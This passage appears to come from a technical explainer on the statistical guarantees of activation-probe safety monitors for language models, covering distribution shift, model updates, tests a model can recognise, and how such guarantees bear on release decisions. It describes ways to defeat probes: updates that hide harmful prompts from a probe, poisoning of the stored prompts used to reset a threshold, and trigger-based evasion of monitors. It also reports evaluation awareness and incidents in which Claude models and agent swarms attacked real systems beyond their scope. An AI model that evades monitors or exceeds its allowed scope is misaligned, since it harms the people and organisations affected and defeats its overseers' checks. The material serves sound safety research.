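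Giving recent examples more weight limits the loss of coverage when the distribution drifts. Suppose the distribution drifts by up to 0.00001 with each prompt, and the weights fall off with age and sum to m, including a weight of 1 for the new prompt. The loss is then at most about 0.00002 × m. A smaller m lowers this bound, but the interval is infinite unless m is at least 1/α, where α is the allowed miss rate. For a miss rate of 1%, m can be as low as about 100, which limits the loss to about 0.2 percentage points. For a miss rate of 0.1%, m must be at least 1,000, and the loss can reach 2 percentage points, which is 20 times the allowed rate.

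Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version that compares only the prediction errors, so a change of topic that leaves the errors alike doesn't lower the guaranteed coverage. But the developer usually doesn't know these distances, so the result is better for understanding how much drift is tolerable than for certifying a particular service.

#### Adjusting after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the shift by correcting for it as it happens. After each prediction, the method changes the miss rate that it uses to build the next interval:

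next rate = current rate + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. A miss therefore makes the next interval wider. Adding up T of these steps gives

average miss rate = α + (first rate − last rate) / (γT).

The rate in use can't go far below 0 or above 1, because the interval becomes infinite at 0 and empty at 1. So the last term shrinks as T grows, even if an attacker chooses the inputs. With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, the miss rate over 100,000 prompts is within 0.1 percentage points of 1%.

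This guarantee covers only the long-run average, and the method can meet it with useless intervals. In the example, two misses in a row would lower the rate in use from 0.01 to about −0.01, and the interval would be infinite for about the next 100 prompts. A catastrophic prompt also counts as only one miss.

The method requires checking after each prediction whether the interval contained the true value, which is easy for a relation between two features but harder for a model's answers.

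### Coverage measured on unfamiliar inputs

Kotte also tested conformal risk control with output-based confidence scores under distribution shift. When the calibration and test data came from different dates or source documents, the error rate exceeded its target in 15 of 25 configurations with a fixed threshold and in 1 of 25 with an adaptive one. However, the adaptive rule as printed lowers the confidence threshold after errors, which would make the system answer more often. The comparison is hard to interpret unless the experiments instead raised the threshold after errors.

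Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another. With both fixed and adaptive thresholds, the loss exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The models' average loss on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so no threshold could have met the target without declining many inputs. The loss never exceeded the target with a monitor that received the loss on every input, including those it declined, and gave no output when it could not certify the target.

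Wang and colleagues provide the closest measurements for scores based on internal activations. When they calibrated on exam questions in one subject and tested on another, the layer-wise score's answer sets missed the correct answer on 11.9% of questions on average, compared with 14.4% for the output-based method. The layer-wise sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. They do not state the target miss rate for these averages. If it was 10%, both methods exceeded it for all five models. At that target without a change of subject, the layer-wise score had missed on 8.7% of questions. Using internal activations seems to reduce the damage from distribution shift, but Wang and colleagues do not claim that it restores the guarantee.

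Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested their certificate for sparse autoencoders on corrupted text. They kept the feature pool from clean web text and evaluated 70,000 sequences under each condition. For all three models, the certificate stayed below the loss from uniform guessing when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when the sequences were entirely random tokens.

The certificate for clean text did not carry over to corrupted text in this experiment. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured all three quantities again under each condition, so the result shows that a new certificate was possible after moderate corruption. With 15% of tokens replaced, only about 0.6% of 32-token sequences remain unchanged, so the total variation distance between clean and corrupted text is probably close to 1, and adding it to the old bound would make that bound vacuous. The measured change was far smaller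 than this worst case, which is a good reason to measure again whenever data from the new distribution are available.

Even new examples from the same benchmark can differ enough to weaken a guarantee. In Gao's test on hidden instructions, a threshold set to limit false alarms to 10% produced about 19%.

### After a model update

Updating the model changes the functions a(x) and b(x), so the violation rate can change even if the mix of prompts stays the same. No bound on how much the inputs shift can account for this.

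Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways, and tested the original probes on the updated models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA applied to a quantised model did so in 54%.

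The frequency of large accuracy drops also varied by type of probe. They occurred in 57% of cases for private information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for a probe that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them. Drift in only one of the two readings could therefore break a guarantee about harm and refusal. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information had moved to a different direction rather than disappeared.

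Some larger updates preserve a probe's ranking of inputs well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model. Probes trained on the original models still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the fine-tuned models, although the internal representations had rotated.

#### Thresholds move even when rankings don't

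A probe's false-alarm rate can change even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five of the 18 comparisons.

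| Update | New false-alarm rate, relative to old | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 times | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 times | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 times | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
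| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first of these updates, false alarms rose from about 1% to 15%. If harmless scores followed a Gaussian distribution, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would produce this increase. AUROC would not change, because harmful prompts would still rank above harmless ones as often as before. The last update is more dangerous because the alarm fired less often and missed most harmful prompts, yet a developer who monitored only AUROC would have seen almost no difference. Several of the updates also changed the model's configuration or the prompt format, so the new weights may not be the only cause of these shifts.

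Shire and Kim found that they could detect most of these problems using only the means and standard deviations of the scores on stored harmless prompts before and after an update. Across all the layers in the first group of updates, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. The first check also cleared 90% of the other cases.

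Scoring the stored prompts with the new model and setting a new threshold returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This needs no new labels. If the stored prompts represent current harmless traffic, the developer can also get a new guarantee from the earlier order-statistic rule. Duan's preferred repair, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones, restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair without changing the threshold, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other.

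The developer in the running example can similarly run the stored test prompts through the new model and calculate a new bound on the violation rate. The prompts remain suitable as long as nobody used them to train or select the update. If 3,000 of them activate the harm feature in the new model, this takes 3,000 short runs, which is much less work than finding the prompts.

#### Updates that target the probe

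A model may also be changed specifically to lower a probe's score, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does by fine-tuning. If the probe stays fixed, its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. One remedy the paper tests is to keep training the probe as the model changes.

Shire and Kim also let an attacker control the update. The attacker tried to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, without triggering either the AUROC check or the check on harmless scores. A later check with labelled harmful prompts from each category detected all three successes.

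Setting a new threshold creates another opportunity for attack. With 1,000 stored harmless prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores to the stored set can control it. When Shire and Kim tested this, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Why proofs survive changes in frequency

If a proof shows that every input in the scope S satisfies the relation, changing how often each input occurs can't cause a violation. Under a statistical guarantee, some inputs can still violate the relation, and an attacker who finds one such prompt can send only that prompt and raise the violation rate to 100%.

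Outside S, the proof gives no information. The violation rate is therefore at most the share of inputs that fall outside the scope:

v′ ≤ P(x is not in S), with x drawn from D′.

If the share of traffic outside S rises from 0.1% in testing to 5% later, the bound also rises to 5%. Even if the system checks each activation against a box at run time, an attacker will choose inputs whose activations fall outside it, so the system needs a safe way to handle those inputs, such as refusing them or sending them to a slower check.

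An update to the model usually invalidates a proof that depends on its weights. The short proof about the cube around (2, −1, 3) depends only on a direction and a threshold, so it would remain valid after any update. But in the updated model, harmful prompts might fall outside the cube, or the direction might no longer represent refusal.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates a gap between the tested distribution and the one in use. It can only recognise a test from something in its input, such as an unrealistic request or a simulated tool, so this is a shift in the mix of inputs, and the density ratio applies. If the model recognises 99% of test prompts as tests but none of the prompts in use, unrecognised prompts are 100 times as common in use as in testing. A violation rate of at most 0.1% in testing would then allow a rate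 of up to 10% in use.

Of 3,000 clean trials, only about 30 would involve prompts that the model did not recognise, and 30 clean trials support an upper bound of 9.5% at 95% confidence. If the model recognised every test prompt, the tests would provide no bound on its behaviour in use, and adding more prompts would not help unless they were more realistic.

Shire and Kim cite research in which researchers fine-tuned a model so that, whenever a trigger was present, it evaded monitors it had not encountered in training. Such a trigger could be a sign that the input is not a test. The researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, so their result does not show that ordinary training produces it.

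Guarantees about internal features have an advantage here because a developer can check them by replaying logged prompts. If the replay is exact, including any system instructions and earlier messages, the model computes the same activations as it did for the user, apart from small numerical differences, and no cue reveals the replay. Cues that reveal a test can still appear when real harmful prompts are so rare that the developer has to write some, or when an agent acts in a simulated environment whose responses differ from real ones.

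A developer could check for this problem by training a probe to distinguish test prompts from logged ones. If the probe succeeds easily, the model has information it could use to behave differently on the two sets, although it may not use it. If the probe fails, that is only weak reassurance, because the model might represent the difference in a way the probe can't detect.

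## Whether the guarantees can support a deployment decision

Suppose the developer in the running example has shown that the refusal feature is inactive on at most one in a million of the prompts that activate the harm feature. To get from this bound to "deploy the model", the developer needs five premises:

- the readings track the concepts of harm and refusal;
- the relation between them bears on whether harm occurs;
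- the tested inputs represent the ones the model will meet in use;
- the remaining violations are tolerable at the scale of the service;
- other safeguards cover the routes to harm that the relation doesn't.

Label error can matter far more than the violation rate, as in the earlier inequality between readings and concepts. A bound on actual harm also has to include the share of harmful requests on which the model complies even though the refusal feature is active. If the harm feature misses 2% of harmful requests and this share is 0.5%, up to about 2.5% of harmful requests could get a harmful reply, whether the bound on violations is one in a million or one in a billion.

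### Evidence for each premise

To bound the share of harmful requests that the harm feature misses, the developer needs fresh, human-labelled prompts. A bound of one in a million would require about 3 million harmful prompts with no misses, and nearly perfect labels. People who grade harmfulness disagree far more often than one time in a million, so label error will probably remain the largest term in the bound.

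To test the link to harm, the developer can sample replies to prompts on which the refusal feature is active and count how many comply. If the guarantee is meant to justify an alarm, acting on the alarm must also help. Gao ranks claims about alarms by strength. The weakest is that a probe can read a property from activations, a stronger one is that it predicts the property better than a good monitor that doesn't use activations, and the strongest is that the alarm works at a fixed threshold. None of the four settings in the audit supported the strongest claim. Gao treats whether intervening helps as a separate question, and cites earlier work in which acting on warnings from a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful.

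The premise about tested inputs is hard to establish because failure rates depend heavily on test conditions. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Mythos 5 described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same model on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access enabled and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for this rate is roughly 10–36%. The rate comes from one exercise under unusual conditions, so it doesn't contradict the announcement, but neither result can be used in place of the other.

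Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a small public trial can bring the tests closer to real use, but note that this doesn't deal with changes over time.

No sample of prompts can show that the developer has thought of every route to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Nobody had asked for a real attack, so the harm feature might have stayed off, and "harm implies refusal" could have held in all four cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the completeness of its list of dangers as a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient",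 that needs its own argument.

### A small rate over a billion queries

Jones and colleagues contrast typical test sets, which contain hundreds to thousands of queries, with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. At a violation rate of 10⁻⁶, a billion relevant queries would produce an expected

10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 violations.

In the running example, only one prompt in 10,000 is relevant, meaning that it activates the harm feature. A service that receives a billion prompts a day would therefore get 100,000 relevant ones a day, and the expected number of violations would be about 37 a year. It would take about 27 years to reach 1,000.

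Not every violation causes harm. If the model still refuses in nine out of ten violations, 1,000 violations produce 100 harmful replies, and if only one in ten of those replies is useful to the person who asked, ten can cause harm. Both rates need their own evidence. Violations may well be the cases where the model is least likely to refuse through another mechanism.

For tolerable harms, such as offensive replies or bad advice that someone can correct, the expected number of failures is a reasonable measure. The developer can also learn from the failures. If they share a cause and the developer fixes it after noticing the tenth, the other 990 may never happen.

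A catastrophe leaves no such opportunity, so the decision depends on the probability of even one. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and it grows with the number of queries. If each of a billion queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% over the same number of queries requires an average probability of about 10⁻¹¹ per query. Showing by sampling, at 95% confidence, that the probability is this low would take about 300 billion relevant trials without a failure.

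The same failure can also move from one category to the other as models improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an equally misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. A tolerance that was acceptable for one model may therefore be too high for its successor, even if the measured failure rate hasn't changed.

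### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual target for an airliner's systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish rates this low. By the zero-failure bound, establishing this rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once.

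Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking how much confidence a clean record should give. Without strong prior evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. A simple version for separate trials starts by treating every violation rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is

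(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean trials, this gives a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and a 0.3% chance that the next million will be.

Running time is less of an obstacle for relations between internal features, but relevant, independent prompts are scarce. In the running example, even a service that receives a billion prompts a day would take decades to collect enough of these for a bound of 10⁻⁹, and the oldest would hardly represent current use.

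### What can reduce the burden on testing

The usual reply is that testing is never the only evidence. Earlier experience, an explanation of the mechanism or a proof about part of the system can justify some confidence before the tests begin.

Suppose such evidence justifies 90% confidence that violations are impossible, but gives no indication of how common they are if they are possible. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) develops a kind of worst-case calculation that can combine this confidence with the test results. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n will all be clean is at least 97%, whatever the unknown rate. For the next 1,000n trials, the guaranteed chance is only 90.1%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior evidence, so the case for a deployment much larger than the test depends on whether the 90% was justified.

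It is difficult to judge whether the guarantees can support a decision to deploy a new kind of model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. This evidence is relevant but becomes weaker if new capabilities or training methods change how models behave.

#### Staged release

A developer can also begin with few users and expand only while no violations are found. If the first stage has n relevant queries and no violations, the violation rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. A second stage ten times as large could then have up to about 30 expected violations. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each violation does. Expanding in stages limits the damage from failures that the developer can notice and correct, but a catastrophic failure might happen without any earlier warning.

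Relations between features have an advantage here because the developer can log every violation, including harmless ones. A rise in harmless violations could warn the developer before a serious one occurs, if the two kinds share a cause.

#### Multiplying failure rates

Several safeguards together can achieve a lower failure rate than any of them alone. If the model fails to refuse one harmful request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one in a million. But the correct formula is

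P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model fails).

Multiplying the two overall failure rates is valid only if the filter is no more likely to fail on requests where the model fails than on other requests. At worst, both fail on the same requests, and the combined failure rate is one in 1,000.

Safeguards can fail together even if different teams built them. Suppose 1% of harmful requests use unusual phrasing, and each safeguard fails on 10% of these requests and never on others. Each then fails on one in 1,000 harmful requests overall. Even if their failures are independent among the unusual requests, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of harmful requests, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

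Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in a 1986 experiment with 27 programs written separately to one specification. The programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. An activation probe and the model's own refusal are even more likely to share failures, because both depend on the model representing the request as harmful. If a filter uses a different model to read the text, its failures should be less dependent on theirs, although an attacker can search for wording that defeats both models.

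Measuring the dependence still takes a lot of data. To show that the filter misses at most 1% of the requests on which the model fails, the developer has to test it on 299 such requests without a miss. If the model fails on one in 1,000 harmful requests, finding those 299 takes about 300,000 harmful requests. The result would support a claim that the combined failure rate is at most about 10⁻⁵, but testing the two safeguards together on 300,000 requests without a failure would have supported the same claim directly. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to redundant software, arguing that engineers who need an extremely low combined failure rate have to assume independence because they can't test for it. Deliberately searching for the model's failures would take fewer requests, but the filter might perform differently on the failures found that way.

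An average rate can be misleading when incidents share a cause, as the four cybersecurity incidents did. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, with the same configuration error. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, which suggests an average rate of about eight in a billion. But the rate must have been far higher in the misconfigured tests, and the average includes millions of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

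### Guaranteed safe AI

The "guaranteed safe AI" programme aims for a proof about the effects of an AI system instead of its internal features. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
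- a verifier, which provides a proof that others can check, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI system that controls pressure in a chemical reactor, the world model would describe the reactor's physics and the possible errors in its sensors, and the specification would set a maximum pressure. The verifier would check each proposed action and pass control to a simpler system if it couldn't prove the action safe. Nobody would have to know what the controller's internal features represent, so the deployment argument would not need its first two premises.

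The guarantee would depend on a premise about the world model instead of one about tested inputs. That premise is plausible for a reactor but much less so for a chatbot, because a proof that no reply will help anyone make a weapon would require a model of what people already know and what they will do with the text. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the most serious threats involve biological and social systems that nobody can model or measure in enough detail for strong proofs.

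Supporters can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that AI systems will help build both the world models and the proofs. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two AI models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But a mathematical theorem needs no world model, so faster proving helps most with systems that engineers can already describe well. Dickson's objection remains strong for general-purpose models.

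### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The five premises at the start of this section could form part of one.

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of the argument's five premises. If the premises are independent, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 75%. To be at least 99% confident in the whole argument without assuming independence, the developer needs 99.8% confidence in each premise.

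Doubts about the argument can also outweigh a very low calculated risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an argument shows that a failure has probability 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the probability is 10⁻³. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Further trials under the same assumptions would not reduce it. The developer would have to look for flaws in the argument.

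It is unclear how to choose numbers such as 95% or 1%. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) showed that the proposed methods for calculating confidence can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them was trustworthy in practice. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply an existing assurance method to a safety case about cyber misuse. They question whether confidence should be expressed as a number, and propose a way to decide which possible objections to investigate first. A bound on a violation rate is evidence for one claim in a safety case, so its 95% confidence shouldn't be reported as confidence in the whole case.

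### How laboratories have made release decisions

No laboratory appears to have based a release decision on a numerical guarantee about internal features, though companies keep some of their evidence private. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tie safeguards to capability levels defined in words.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* also grades its main claims in words. For example, it argues that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These grades avoid false precision, but they make it hard to tell how much new evidence should change the conclusion.

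Outside reviewers can disagree with part of the argument while accepting its conclusion. The evaluation organisation METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive private data for that review, whereas Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the second review but made no redactions.

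Results from behavioural tests are often qualitative too. Anthropic searched for critical-severity jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 and reported no evidence of one, but this does not put an upper bound on how often jailbreaks succeed. The related Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harm on Anthropic's own chat service, so its safety there depended partly on something outside the model.

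#### How interpretability evidence was used

Anthropic has used internal readings mainly to judge how far to trust other tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of at least 6 means that the readings link a choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

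These percentages describe audit transcripts and depend on how the judge interpreted the readings. They don't bound how often any relation fails in use, but they are still useful because they suggest that good behaviour in many of the audits may partly reflect the model's belief that it was being tested.

cheema's main criticism is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Without one, a reader can't tell how much to adjust the audit results. An intervention can provide some of this evidence. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This is a causal result about internal features that bears directly on a release assessment, although it carried no guarantee for deployment.

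Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on the ability to look inside it. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two of work will show with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A bound on the features of existing models could not settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about systems that nobody has built.

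#### Anthropic's pause on general releases

In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and replies. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

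The six-week delay was a separate measure, despite the title of Johnson's article. It applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

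The pause on releases shows that a misuse filter's performance can decide whether a model goes on general sale. The quoted passage includes no error rate and no information on whether the classifiers read activations. Cunningham and colleagues described an earlier Anthropic classifier whose first stage was an activation probe, but the classifiers in the pause could work differently. It would therefore be a mistake to count the pause as a decision based on internal features.

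### Which decisions need the most evidence

The evidence a developer needs depends on what happens if the guarantee is wrong. The four decisions below are ordered from least to most demanding.

| Decision | Result if the guarantee is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an alarm | Wasted checks, or missed cases that other safeguards may catch | A limit on false alarms, and detection measured on fresh attacks |
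| Limited release | Harm through a small group of known users | A bound for that group's traffic, with monitoring and a way to withdraw access |
| General release | Harm through strangers, including attackers who adapt | Evidence for all five premises, and safeguards tested together under attack |
| Removing another safeguard | Cases that the old safeguard caught now get through | Proof or measurement that the remaining safeguards catch those cases |

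The guarantees can most easily support a decision to deploy an alarm that only triggers a second check. The developer can set the alarm's threshold from a few hundred harmless cases and recalibrate it when traffic changes. A false alarm usually uses some extra computation, and a missed case usually leaves the system about as safe as it was without the alarm, unless people start to rely on the alarm.

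Limited release reduces the number of queries and gives the developer more control. Suppose 1,000 approved users each send 100 relevant queries a day for 90 days. At a violation rate of 10⁻⁶, these 9 million queries would produce about nine violations, and the developer could investigate each one. But approved users may also have access to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In November 2026, the company offered one model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 was open to all users, which Anthropic attributes to its strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2.

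For a general release, a bound on a relation between features can add to the evidence from red-teaming, filters and monitoring, but it can't replace them. If the possible harm is catastrophic, no feasible sample could show that failures are rare enough, and the decision will depend mostly on evidence about mechanisms, the strength of the other safeguards and judgment.

Removing a safeguard needs the most evidence because the system's good record dates from when that safeguard was in place. Suppose the model complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and a text filter stops 99% of the harmful replies. Users then receive harmful replies to one harmful request in 100,000. If the developer replaces the filter with an activation probe that detects 99% of harmful requests overall, that rate might stay the same. But if the model complies mainly when it fails to represent a request as harmful, the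 probe could miss most of the requests the model complies with, and the rate could rise almost a hundredfold.

The developer can test this before removing anything. The filter's log contains the harmful replies it stopped, and the probe can score the requests that led to them. If the probe flags all of 299 independent cases, it misses at most 1% of such requests, at 95% confidence. The log can't include harmful replies that the filter missed, or attacks that people will design once they know the filter is gone. It would therefore be safer to run the probe alongside the filter first and let attackers test the probe on its own.
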